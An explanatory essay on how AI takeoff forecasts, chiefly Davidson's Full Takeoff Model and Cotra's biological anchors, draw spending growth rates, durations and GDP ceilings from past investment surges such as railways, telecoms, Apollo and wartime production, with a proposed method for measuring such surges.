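# Using Past Investment Surges to Forecast How Fast AI Spending Grows

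## What a takeoff model asks of past investment surges

An investment surge is a period in which spending on one technology or project grows much faster than the rest of the economy. Britain had one when it built its railways in the 1840s, and the United States had one when telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) use past surges to estimate how fast AI spending could grow once investors and governments decide that AI is worth a great deal, because there is little other evidence to draw on.

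These forecasts come from takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how quickly AI goes from automating a modest share of work to automating nearly all of it. One of the most detailed is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson acknowledged that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary.

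### Effective compute and the growth identity

The Full Takeoff Model is "compute-centric", meaning that it makes an AI system's capability depend on its effective compute. Effective compute is the compute used in training (the number of arithmetic operations) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with half the operations, the same amount of training compute yields twice as much effective compute.

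The approach grew out of Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" is transformative AI). Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, divides that forecast into three parts: how much computing it would take to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms reduce that amount, and how fast training runs grow. Davidson added the effect of AI doing some of the research itself. A later model, *GATE* (2025), also uses investment to project effective compute, and effective compute to project the automation of tasks. This approach depends on the assumption that enough computing, used well, would be sufficient for human-level AI. A reader who thinks human-level AI needs a different kind of algorithm will not trust the resulting dates, though the question of how fast spending can grow remains.

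The arithmetic is short. Let E be the effective compute of the largest training run, S the money spent on computing for that run, H the computing that a dollar buys, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. Then

E = S × H × A

and, because the growth rates of multiplied quantities add up,

g(E) = g(S) + g(H) + g(A).

In words: growth of effective compute = growth of spending on computing + growth of computing per dollar + growth of algorithmic efficiency.

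The addition is exact only for instantaneous growth rates. A quantity growing at a constant instantaneous rate g is multiplied by e^(gt) after t years. Ordinary yearly percentages do not add exactly. If three quantities each grow by 40% in a year, their product grows by 174%, not the 120% that addition would give. The two measures nearly agree at low rates and differ more at higher ones. An instantaneous rate of 22% is about 25% a year, and 28% is about 32% a year.

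The time needed to multiply effective compute by some factor F is therefore ln(F) divided by g(E). Take F = 10,000, which is also Davidson's best guess for the distance between the 20% and 100% milestones. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21. Suppose that computing per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 28%, which means doubling about every two and a half years, and let only the growth of spending vary:

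| Growth of spending | Growth of effective compute | Years to gain a factor of 10,000 | Spending multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 59% | 15.6 | 1.6 |
| 28% | 84% | 11.0 | 22 |
| 53% | 109% | 8.4 | 88 |

The upper two rows follow a calculation in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, which rounds the results to 15 and 11 years. The calculation takes its rates from Cotra's forecast, where spending on the largest training run grows 28% a year until it reaches 1% of American GDP and 3% a year after that. The bottom row adds a further 25 percentage points to the growth rate of spending.

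Raising spending growth from 3% to 28% saves between four and five years, and the next 25 points save about two and a half. An error in assumed spending growth therefore changes the forecast most when that growth is slow, and less when chips and algorithms are improving quickly by themselves. In the last column of the bottom row, the cost of a training run rises from $1 billion to $88 billion, so anyone who assumes 53% growth also has to explain where the money comes from.

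Spending deserves this attention because it has contributed the most to growth in effective compute. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimated that effective compute in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year over the previous decade. He attributed about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year to higher spending, 0.4 to better algorithms and 0.1 to cheaper computing.

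Two things complicate the use of historical precedents. First, spending on the largest training run is the world's total spending on computing multiplied by the share of the world's computing that goes into that run. A company can raise the share quickly by taking chips away from other uses, without anyone building a factory, but the share can never pass 100%. Railways and power stations are precedents for growth in total spending, which requires somebody to produce more of something, but not for growth in the share. Second, money also pays for research. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on chip research raises computing per dollar and spending on software research raises algorithmic efficiency, so a surge raises all three terms of the identity, though the research takes effect after a delay.

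### Wake-up, and the three numbers it needs

Takeoff models usually assume that the growth rate of spending changes over time, rather than staying at 28% or 53%. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending grows at roughly its recent pace until what Davidson called "wake up", the point at which investors and governments recognise AI's value. Spending then grows faster until it reaches a ceiling, set as a share of GDP or of world output. After that, it can rise only about as fast as the economy.

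The case for expecting such a change of pace is that spending on AI was small relative to its potential value. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Research spending at the time was about $100 billion a year on computer hardware and $20 billion on AI software. If the potential is anywhere near that large, people who come to believe in it have reason to spend far more. But they may not be able to raise the money, because a firm that cannot capture the value it creates may be unable to fund the next training run, however valuable AI is to everyone else. The model does not include firms weighing costs against profits, and Davidson described its treatment of investment before and after wake-up as "hacky assumptions".

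The simulation determines the date of wake-up, which occurs once AI could readily automate enough tasks. Davidson's best guess for this threshold is about 6%. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* therefore lists the year of wake-up among the results. The user has to supply the growth rates before and after that date as inputs.

Giving recognition a single date is a simplification. The usual illustration is the atomic bomb, whose history *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, retells with AI in mind. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible, but his colleagues played the idea down. Experimental results then won over many of the sceptics, and the government acted only when most of the scientists agreed. In that story, recognition spreads from person to person over years, while the spending starts rather suddenly and is therefore easier for a forecaster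 to date.

Wake-up also changes what holds spending back. Before it, growth is demand-limited, meaning buyers could get more chips if they were willing to pay for them. Afterwards, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, growth is supply-limited, because the world cannot design and manufacture chips as fast as buyers want them. The historical question is therefore how quickly industries have expanded output when demand was effectively not the constraint. The report also uses dollars as a stand-in for numbers of chips and leaves out any rise in chip prices. Historical spending records include price rises, which in a shortage can make spending soar while output barely grows.

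A model built this way needs three numbers from the past:

- a growth rate, for how fast spending rises after wake-up;
- a duration, for how many years the fast growth lasts;
- a ceiling, for the share of GDP at which it stops.

The ceiling on spending can matter as much as the growth rate. If spending in the example above grows at 28% for five years, then reaches its ceiling and slows to 3%, reaching the factor of 10,000 takes 13.5 years instead of 11.

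The three numbers depend on each other. If spending grows from a share b of GDP (the base) to a share c (the ceiling) at rate g while the economy grows at rate n, the fast growth lasts ln(c/b) / (g − n) years. For example, spending takes 9.2 years to rise from 0.1% to 1% of GDP if it grows at 28% and the economy grows at 3%. A modeller who enters a rate and a ceiling therefore also sets a duration, perhaps without noticing. This is a good reason to collect durations from history separately. If spending in comparable surges peaked after five years, a model in which the surge lasts nine years has a problem, even if its growth rate and ceiling each look reasonable.

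When the models were built, there was too little data on AI to estimate these numbers. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the market for AI chips at probably about $20 billion a year, and spending on software staff for leading AI systems at between $10 billion and $100 billion, a range too wide to give a growth rate. The AI chip market did have a measured growth rate of about 30%, but Davidson suspected that much of this growth came from factories switching from other chips to AI chips, which can continue only until AI chips are most of what they make.

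The main difficulty is that all of these figures came from before wake-up, which better bookkeeping would not have fixed. They described spending by people who, the model assumes, had not yet understood what they were buying. AI spending has since become large enough to measure like the older cases, but the surge's duration and ceiling cannot be measured while it is still under way.

### The precedents

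The candidates below include private booms, government projects and a war economy.

- British railways: Parliament approved thousands of miles of new line between 1844 and 1847, and spending on construction peaked in 1847.
- American railways: companies built the network in bursts between the 1850s and the early 1890s, with financial panics in 1857, 1873 and 1893.
- Electrification: in the United States it ran from 1882, when Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York, to about 1930, by which time most factories and city homes had electricity.
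- The telecom and dot-com buildout: from 1995 to 2002, companies raced to build networks and websites for the internet traffic they expected, and then cut their spending sharply.
- The Manhattan Project: the American government developed and built the atomic bomb in a programme that ran from 1942 to 1946.
- Apollo: the United States committed itself in 1961 to landing people on the Moon and made its last landing in 1972.
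- War production: between 1939 and 1945 the countries fighting the Second World War turned much of their industry over to munitions, the United States from 1940.

### Why the choice of reference class decides the answer

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to forecast from. Using one lets the forecaster start from records of actual spending instead of a guess about AI. But the forecaster still has to guess which cases belong, and that guess is easier to overlook. AI has something in common with all seven cases. Private companies are building infrastructure ahead of proven demand, as railway and telecom companies did. Like electricity, AI may be useful in almost every industry, which could mean decades of gradual adoption. Governments see it as a matter of national rivalry, as they saw the atomic bomb and the Moon landing.

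Even choosing between two similar past surges can change the result by years. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives growth rates for two US federal research budgets from the early Cold War: 15% for defence from 1950 to 1962, and 36% for space from 1954 to 1966. As an illustration, if we use these rates for the spending term in the earlier example, a 10,000-fold gain takes 13 years at the defence rate and 10 at the space rate. The space budget grew faster partly because it started from very little, so it is a plausible guide for a technology on which people spend almost nothing but a poor one for a technology that already absorbs a visible share of GDP.

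The choice of reference class can also directly set the ceiling on spending. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* assumes a government-led project whose spending on computing reaches a share of American GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. It takes political support and funding as given, and concludes that such a project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. The budget comes from the choice of comparison, so sizing the project by the railways of the 1840s would have given a different budget, even with the same facts about chips and electricity.

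The list of precedents also suffers from selection bias. The seven are famous because spending on them soared, so the list omits technologies that investors recognised as valuable but funded slowly. This affects the growth rate only slightly, because the model needs an estimate of how fast spending rises given that a surge happens. The bias is more serious for the assumption that recognition leads to a surge, because a list made up entirely of surges cannot test it.

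The three numbers can also come from different classes. War production comes closest to the supply-limited growth that the *Takeoff speeds report* predicts after wake-up, so it is a natural source for a growth rate. But the war ended for military reasons, and Apollo had a fixed goal that it could reach, so neither is much of a guide to how long private investors will keep paying for something whose returns are still uncertain. The railway and telecom booms are better guides to that.

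## How existing AI forecasts took growth rates from history

Davidson needed growth rates for the Full Takeoff Model and explained the choices in the "Rising AI investments" section of the *Takeoff speeds report*. The section's main historical comparisons are wartime munitions and Cold War research budgets, and most of the other evidence comes from the chip industry's recent growth. It does not mention railways, electrification or telecoms. Davidson described the results as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and thought one significant figure would suit them better than two.

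All the growth rates in that section are instantaneous, and the tables below add the yearly equivalents.

### Worldwide chip output

Davidson expected that once buyers grasped AI's potential value, they would want more chips than anyone could make, so supply would limit growth after this wake-up. Davidson therefore looked for cases in which demand was not the main limit on output.

| Comparison | Growth, instantaneous | Growth per year | Range after Davidson's adjustment | Midpoint |
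|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6–18% | 6–20% | 5–20% | left out |
| TSMC revenue | 14–29% | 15–34% | 15–30% | 22.5% |
| Wartime munitions | 20–45% | 22–57% | 20–30% | 25% |
| Time to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 15–42% | 10–25% | 17.5% |

Semiconductor revenue grew at 6% from 2012 to 2020 and at 18% from 2018 to 2020. This revenue comes from sales in an ordinary market, where demand determines growth. Davidson gave these growth rates the least weight and left them out of the final average.

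TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, comes closer to the supply-limited case, since a single company can take customers from its rivals even when the whole market grows slowly. Its revenue grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021, and 29% a year in the last two of those years. Its capital expenditure was growing 35% a year, which suggests it was adding capacity and not just raising prices. But its workforce grew only 8% a year, so Davidson doubted that output could keep growing at 30% for long. TSMC can also hire experts away from competitors, which the industry as a whole cannot do.

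Munitions output in the countries fighting the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45%. American output grew at up to 80%, from a lower base relative to GDP. Davidson lowered the range to 20% to 30% because much of the wartime growth came from converting existing factories, and car factories can't be converted to make cutting-edge chips.

The last row is calculated from the time needed to build a chip factory, with estimates running from two to five years. If the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one, the growth rate is ln(2) divided by that time, which gives 35% for two years and 14% for five. This assumes that the staff of each existing factory can help set up a new one while training its staff. Davidson thought this assumption was optimistic and lowered the range.

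The central estimate is the average of the three remaining midpoints:

(22.5 + 25 + 17.5) / 3 = 21.7, or about 22%.

At that rate, output doubles about every three years. Davidson would have been surprised by a true rate below 10%, which seemed too slow for a world doing its best to make chips, or above 40%, which would mean doubling production in under 21 months.

The average uses Davidson's adjusted ranges. The midpoints of the unadjusted ranges for the same three rows average 26%. If we keep the adjustments but add semiconductor revenue back in, the average is 19%. So these choices change the average less than the width of Davidson's bounds might suggest.

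A bigger worry is that the periods are short. The upper figures for semiconductors and TSMC each cover only two years, and Davidson conceded that the semiconductor figure might reflect a temporary spike in demand. The model keeps the 22% growth rate going until spending on computing reaches its ceiling. Even starting from the whole semiconductor industry's sales of $550 billion a year, spending would take about 14 years to reach 10% of world output at that rate if the economy grows at 3%. Nothing in the section tests whether a surge can last that long.

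Davidson based the ceiling on wages rather than on a past surge. Workers receive about 60% of GDP as wages, and Davidson reasoned that if AI comes to do the work of human brains, people might pay a comparable share to rent the chips it runs on. Davidson then cut the share to 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year, to allow for the other costs of running AI and for the chance that AI brings in less money than workers do now.

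The report gives two values for the ceiling, 10% and 30%. The question "Why 30%?" comes right after the ceiling is given as 10%, and a later footnote and the discussion of hardware research also use 30%. The 10% figure looks newer, because the summary that Open Philanthropy published with the report caps spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world GDP. That fits a 10% ceiling if one run can use at most a tenth of the world's computing. Raising the ceiling from 10% to 30% would allow nearly six more years of growth at 22%. Davidson's simulations usually reach full automation before they reach the ceiling, so the choice has little effect on the published results. It matters more to anyone who uses the number in a model with slower progress.

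### The share of chips in one training run

Davidson extrapolated from AI's own history to forecast the share of the world's computing that goes into the largest training run. The compute in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, a rate of 210%. Subtracting 30 points for cheaper computing and 30 for higher worldwide spending on chips leaves 150% growth in the share, or roughly a tenfold rise every 18 months.

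Davidson expected this to slow down, because spreading one run over many more chips raises hard engineering problems. Davidson guessed that it would rise tenfold every two years, and gave the growth rate as about 110%. The recap a few paragraphs later gives 75%, which is closer to tenfold every three years. The Open Philanthropy summary gives a third figure, "3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", although tripling every year is a rate of 110%.

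The headline result uses the lower figure, 75%. Spending on the largest run grows at 22% + 75% = 97% at first, or a factor of 2.6 a year, and at 22% once the share can't rise any further. With 110% for the share, the first rate would be 132%, or a factor of 3.7 a year. Davidson thought anything from 55% to 450% conceivable, so the gap between 75% and 110% is small compared with the uncertainty, but a modeller who copies the 97% is using a lower rate than the argument in the text leads to.

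The fast phase is short in either case. Davidson estimated that a single training run could use at most about 10% of the world's yearly computing in practice, for example 30% of all chips running for four months. The largest run in 2022 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Davidson expected this gap to shrink to between 10 and 100 times by 2030, because companies were enlarging training runs faster than manufacturers were adding chips. A tenfold rise takes about two years at 110% growth and three at 75%. In an extreme case, one large buyer could contract for most of a year's output from TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and make the largest run 100 times bigger almost at once.

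### Research spending on hardware and software

The estimate for hardware research and development (R&D) relies more on government investment surges. The spending growth rates below are adjusted for inflation.

| R&D spending | Period | Growth, instantaneous | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, space | 1954–66 | 36% | 43% |
| Nvidia | 2016–21 | 19% | 21% |
| US federal, civilian | 1950–66 | 17% | 19% |
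| ASML (maker of chip-printing machines) | 2016–21 | 17% | 19% |
| US federal, defence | 1950–62 | 15% | 16% |
| US federal, total | 1937–53 | 11% | 12% |

Davidson took the federal budgets as weak support for growth of 10–30%, and the fast-growing companies as weak support for about 20%. TSMC's research budget was growing at only 4–5%, and research inputs in a range of other fields had grown at 2–10%, which suggested a lower rate. The Covid-19 pandemic suggested that faster growth was possible, since the number of papers on the disease rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. Most of the new authors were probably less useful than the existing experts, but the episode made Davidson more confident that scientists can change fields quickly when they want to.

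The central guess is 17%, this time not based on an average. Davidson called it slightly higher than the trends, but it equals two of the rows above and is below the middle of the 10–30% range. The text also gives its doubling time as 3.5 years, which would mean a rate of 20%. At 17%, spending doubles in about four years, the figure given in the Open Philanthropy summary.

The two documents also give different ceilings for hardware R&D spending. In the full report, growth stops at 3% of world output, which allows about 20 years of 17% annual growth from $70 billion. In the summary, it stops at 1%, which allows about 15 years.

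Davidson offered no historical surge for software R&D and simply raised the hardware figure to 25%, or 28% a year, because the field had a smaller base, of perhaps $10–20 billion, and already seemed to be growing faster than 17%. Counts of people publishing AI papers, weighted by salaries in their countries, implied growth of 20% in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (networks of linked data) between 2012 and 2020. Davidson suspected that all three were too high, partly because many of the new authors were young. The software estimate therefore continues the recent trend, with a small addition for wake-up.

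Davidson also doubted that research budgets would grow at a steady rate. They might more than double in one jump when governments and investors take notice of AI, and then grow more slowly. A jump would bring results sooner, because progress depends on research accumulated over many years and responds late to a change in the yearly growth rate. But Davidson was not sure that the research sector could use so much new money well.

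### How much the growth rates matter in Davidson's model

| Input after wake-up | Central guess | Per year | Doubling time | Davidson would be surprised outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide chip output | 22% | 25% | 3.2 years | 10–40% |
| Hardware R&D | 17% | 19% | 4.1 years | 8–35% |
| Software R&D | 25% | 28% | 2.8 years | 15–40% |

A rough calculation shows how much the range for chip output matters. Suppose the largest training run already uses its maximum share of chips, computing per dollar doubles every three years, and algorithms improve at 31%, Davidson's estimate after wake-up. A 10,000-fold gain in effective compute then takes 14.4 years if chip output grows at 10%, 12.1 years at 22% and 9.8 years at 40%.

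In the full simulation these inputs matter less, because AI takes over part of the research and speeds up everything else. Davidson varied each input between a conservative and an aggressive value and listed the seven that changed takeoff speed the most. The compute needed for full automation came first, and none of the growth rates of spending made the list. Better historical estimates of spending growth would therefore change this model's forecast less than a better estimate of how hard human-level AI is to build. The growth rates matter more in a model where AI does not speed up research.

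Published criticism has dealt more with when the surge begins and what the money buys than with the growth rates. One critic went through the code and found that making full automation a thousand times harder, while leaving the 20% milestone unchanged, oddly brought wake-up forward by about two and a half years. This happens because the model calculates how hard the easiest tasks are from the distance between the 20% and 100% milestones. Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they are probably close together below it too. That is a reason to link the two ranges, but the date of the surge still depends on an assumption that has nothing to do with investors.

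A reviewer of the model argued that a boom attracts investors with no expertise, so each extra dollar of research would achieve less than Davidson assumed. Another reader replied that many industries have ill-informed investors and secretive competitors. This reader granted that AI might eventually attract more hype than anything before it, but did not expect this to change the results much. Neither had data from an earlier boom, although the railway and telecom booms could supply some.

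### Cotra's spending cap

Cotra's 2020 forecast used history to set a ceiling on spending for a single training run. The Manhattan Project and Apollo suggested that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years. Transformative AI would probably be worth more than either, so Cotra raised this to 1% of GDP a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. The whole AI project would cost about five times as much as its final training run, so the ceiling for that run was 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

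The two 1% figures therefore mean different things, and they match only because the project lasts five years and costs five times as much as its final run. If the project cost only twice as much as the final run, the same precedents would imply a cap of 2.5%. Forecasts that quote "1% of GDP, based on the Manhattan Project" tend to leave out this step.

The forecast based its growth rate up to the cap on company finances. The large AI companies each held around $100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow several hundred billion more, so a single run might plausibly cost in the low hundreds of billions by 2040. Reaching that level from $1 billion in 2025 means doubling about every two years, a rate of 35%. Davidson's restatement of the forecast uses a doubling time of 2.5 years, or 28%, which would give only $64 billion in 2040.

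One reader objected to tying the cap to one country's GDP. Multinational companies might raise money from the whole world economy, which would allow about four times as much spending, or about four more years of growth. Cotra had considered using world output, but would have set the cap at a smaller percentage of it because coordination is weaker across the world than within a nation. Cotra chose national GDP because it offered more precedents for comparison. Cotra also thought companies were more likely to underspend than overspend, relative to what would be rational, since they may have trouble raising the capital.

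Another objection was that a government spending 1% of GDP would get far more computing than the cap implies if it forced chip prices down towards cost. Nvidia sells its AI chips for many times what they cost to make. Apollo's share of GDP can be used to set a budget, but not to estimate how much computing that budget would buy.

Professional forecasters expected much slower growth. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest. The median prediction was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and that the cost would then double only every 8.4 years, a rate of 8% a year.

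Davidson let spending on one training run rise to about 1% of world output, roughly four times Cotra's cap. In Davidson's model, spending also keeps doubling every three years after it passes about $200 billion, the point where growth in Cotra's model slows to 3%. According to Open Philanthropy, this faster growth brought full automation forward by about two years.

### Aschenbrenner's comparisons

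Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a wider set of precedents in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He projected that total AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of American GDP, and then looked for comparable investment in the past.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are too small to help forecast AI spending. Aschenbrenner put both at about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, slightly more than half the figure Cotra used for the same projects to set a cap. With Aschenbrenner's figure, Cotra's method would give a cap closer to 0.5% than 1%, before adjusting for AI's greater value.

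The private booms were larger. By Aschenbrenner's figures, telecom companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001, and British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of a year's GDP. That is an average of about 4% of GDP a year for the railways, so 3% for AI has a precedent. The telecom figure is weaker support because it averages less than $170 billion a year over six years, a sixth of what Aschenbrenner expected for AI.

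The wartime comparison uses government borrowing, which exceeded 60% of GDP in America and 100% in Britain during the Second World War. These figures show how much a government under threat can raise, but they are weak evidence of how much one industry can absorb, because the money paid for armies as well as factories.

These comparisons all concern the size of the spending. They make $1 trillion a year look possible, but the 2027 date comes from extending the recent growth of AI computing clusters. Investment can take three years or thirty to reach 4% of GDP, and Aschenbrenner's railway figure is a ten-year total, so it doesn't show how quickly spending rose.

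### Forecasts since 2025

Epoch AI based the size of its "AI Manhattan Project" on past government projects and assumed the project would pool the computing that private companies already own. Pooling raises only the share of chips available for a single training run, so the resulting jump in training compute does not measure how fast spending can grow.

The *Takeoff speeds update* of February 2025 reran Davidson's model with measured trends in place of some of the original guesses. Companies had been multiplying their spending on training by about 2.5 each year, an instantaneous growth rate of 92%. Davidson had guessed 97% for the years just after wake-up. The update places wake-up in 2026, so spending was already growing almost that fast before it. Either wake-up had in effect already begun, or Davidson's guess for growth after wake-up was too low.

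The update assumes that growth slows from 2025 onwards for financial reasons. If the trend held until about 2030, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and about as much again to serve customers. The update treats that as unlikely unless AI already looks very close to human level. It does not base this judgement on any past boom, although railway and telecom records could show what investors will pay for before returns arrive.

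Its central scenario has companies training the leading systems of 2027 in data centres costing about $10 billion, but the author later agreed that the true cost would very likely be higher. One reason is that a training run may account for only a small part of what a company spends on computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. The author conceded that if the final run is nearer 5% of the budget than 50%, the projected runs may still happen, but their stated cost is no longer evidence that companies can afford them.

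## Deciding what to measure in an investment surge

Davidson took yearly growth rates from history, Cotra took a share of GDP, and Aschenbrenner took mostly multi-year totals. Comparing precedents requires taking the same measurements for every case, and some choices about how to measure can change a figure by a factor of two or more.

### What to count

Annual spending suits a takeoff model better than the accumulated stock of track, cable or chips, because the model takes spending as its input and the stock barely shows when a surge ends. *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (Melville Ulmer, 1960) estimates that American railroads cut their yearly spending, adjusted for inflation, by about two thirds between 1871 and 1874. Their stock of track and equipment still grew by about a fifth over those years, even after subtracting wear. The stock is more useful for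 estimating how much AI the world can run at once, since companies keep using last year's chips.

Physical output, such as miles of track, captures what "supply-limited" means better than money does, because higher prices don't inflate it. But the precedents have no common unit of output, and an output growth rate would be meaningless for the Manhattan Project, which produced a handful of bombs. Physical output can also mislead within one industry. Ulmer called miles of track an "admittedly poor indicator" of railroad spending, because companies pay for a line before it opens and also buy other things. Money is therefore the main measure here, with physical output as a check where records exist.

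Adjusting for inflation brings the figures closer to the amount built. Nominal railroad spending fell 10% in 1872, but construction costs rose about 8%, so real spending fell 16%. But the result depends on the price index. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, preferred the GDP deflator (an index of prices across the whole economy) to consumer prices for the Manhattan Project, since atomic bombs are not consumer goods. Nominal figures don't require an index, and dividing them by the same year's nominal GDP takes general inflation out of the share. It makes sense to record nominal figures for every case and add an inflation-adjusted growth rate for wars and other times when prices moved a lot.

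A record needs both growth rates and shares of GDP, because they feed different model inputs.

The spending and the GDP should also cover the same territory. Past surges are easiest to measure within one country, but AI companies build all over the world. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives in October 2025, Justin Fox put capital expenditure at the five hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) at $313 billion a year, or about 1% of American GDP. Some of that money went abroad, so spending within the US was a smaller share. AI spending is therefore also worth measuring as a share of world output.

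The last choice is whether to measure the whole sector or only the new technology. In the same Advisor Perspectives column, American investment in information equipment and software was 4.4% of GDP in mid-2025, while one estimate put spending on AI data centres at 1.3%. Since 2023, AI data centre spending had risen by one percentage point of GDP, but the sector total had risen by only 0.4. The column attributed the gap mainly to imported equipment, but some of it may be money that companies moved from other technology to AI. Counting only the new technology gives faster growth, partly because of such diversion and partly because spending on it starts near zero. Epoch AI compromised by counting only computer spending above its earlier trend, plus data centre construction and networking equipment. A takeoff model needs the narrow figure, but comparing it with the sector total shows how much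 of the growth could be diversion.

### Dating the start

One option is to measure a surge from the date someone first proved the technology works. That date is usually easy to find and doesn't depend on spending records, but the surge may come decades later. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) measures American electrification from 1905, 23 years after Edison opened Pearl Street.

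The first wave of finance is closer to "wake-up" as the term is used in takeoff models, since that is when investors or a legislature committed money. But people can disagree about which commitment counts. President Roosevelt gave the atomic bomb tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) counts Apollo from fiscal year 1960, although Congress did not decide to fund it until 1961.

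A growth threshold dates the start of a surge to the first year that spending grows faster than a set rate. Anyone can apply this rule to any series in the same way, but it guarantees that the first year looks fast, and a single unusual year can trigger it. It also fails when the records begin too late, as in Ulmer's railroad series, which starts in 1870, near the top of a boom.

The choice of starting point can change how a surge looks on a chart. Vanguard, the investment company, plots how much investment rose as a share of GDP from the start of each cycle. Its AI line dips below zero before climbing to about 1.1 percentage points between the third and fourth years. Measuring from the low point instead would make the rise look larger and quicker.

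The growth threshold is the best default for dating the start of a surge because it requires the least judgement. The start year is the first of two consecutive years in which nominal spending grows at least 15%. That is three times the growth rate of an economy with 5% nominal growth, and requiring two years excludes one-year spikes. If yearly records are missing or too rough, the next best choice is to date the start from the first wave of finance.

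### The record sheet

To see how the measurements work, take an invented technology in a country whose GDP is $1,000 billion in year 0 and grows 5% a year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ($ billion) | 10 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| Growth | – | 10% | 18% | 38% | 67% | 40% | 19% | −30% | −29% | −20% |

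The record sheet for this series, and for every real precedent, has seven entries:

| Entry | How to measure it | Invented series |
|---|---|---|
| Start year and rule | First of two consecutive years with growth of at least 15%, or another stated rule | Year 2, threshold |
| Base | Spending in the year before the start, in money and as a share of GDP | $11 billion, 1.0% |
| Peak growth rate | Fastest growth over a single year of the surge | 67% |
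| Sustained growth rate | Fastest average yearly growth over any three consecutive years of the surge | 48% |
| Duration | Years from the start year to the year of highest spending | 4 years |
| Peak share | Highest annual spending as a percentage of GDP in the same year and country | 3.7% |
| Fall after the peak | Drop from the peak to the lowest of the next three years | 60% |

The sustained growth rate is a compound average. Spending rises from $13 billion in year 2 to $42 billion in year 5, a factor of 3.23 over three years. The cube root of 3.23 is 1.48, so the rate is 48% a year. The base is spending in the year before the surge starts, so the rise from base to peak takes one year longer than the duration, or five yearly increases in this example.

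Moving the start by one year in either direction gives these results:

| Start | Base | Duration | Average growth from base to peak | Same, instantaneous | Sustained growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10 billion | 5 years | 31% | 27% | 48% |
| Year 2 | $11 billion | 4 years | 35% | 30% | 48% |
| Year 3 | $13 billion | 3 years | 40% | 34% | 48% |

The sheet uses the sustained growth rate because, unlike the average over the whole surge, it doesn't depend on the start date. The surge's duration is less robust than this rate. Applying the sustained rate to the entire surge would overstate spending. Growth of 48% a year for five years would take spending from $11 billion to $78 billion, but it peaked at $50 billion.

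Confusing annual and instantaneous growth rates causes a bigger error. Growth of 48% a year is equivalent to an instantaneous rate of 39%. If a modeller enters 48% as the instantaneous rate, projected spending grows 62% a year and rises elevenfold in five years instead of sevenfold.

### Why published rankings disagree

Investors have published several tables ranking AI against past surges. In *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2025) ranked nine American investment efforts by share of GDP and described every historical figure as peak spending in a single year. Paul Kedrosky, another investor, used 6% for railroads and 1% for telecoms. In a July 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he put AI data centres at around 20% of the railroad peak. Van Nieuwerburgh's version, a September 2026 Brookings conference paper, instead averages over many years. The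 averages below come from EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

| Share of US GDP | Tunguz, peak year | Kedrosky, peak | Congressional Research Service, peak year | Van Nieuwerburgh, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 6.0% | 6% | – | 2.24% (1870–90) |
| Telecoms | 1.2% | 1% | – | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
| Manhattan Project | 0.9% | – | 0.4% | – |
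| Apollo | 0.7% | – | 0.4% | – |

These figures differ so much that whether AI looks unprecedented depends on which table is used. Van Nieuwerburgh projects AI investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, which is above the railroad average but well below the railroad peak.

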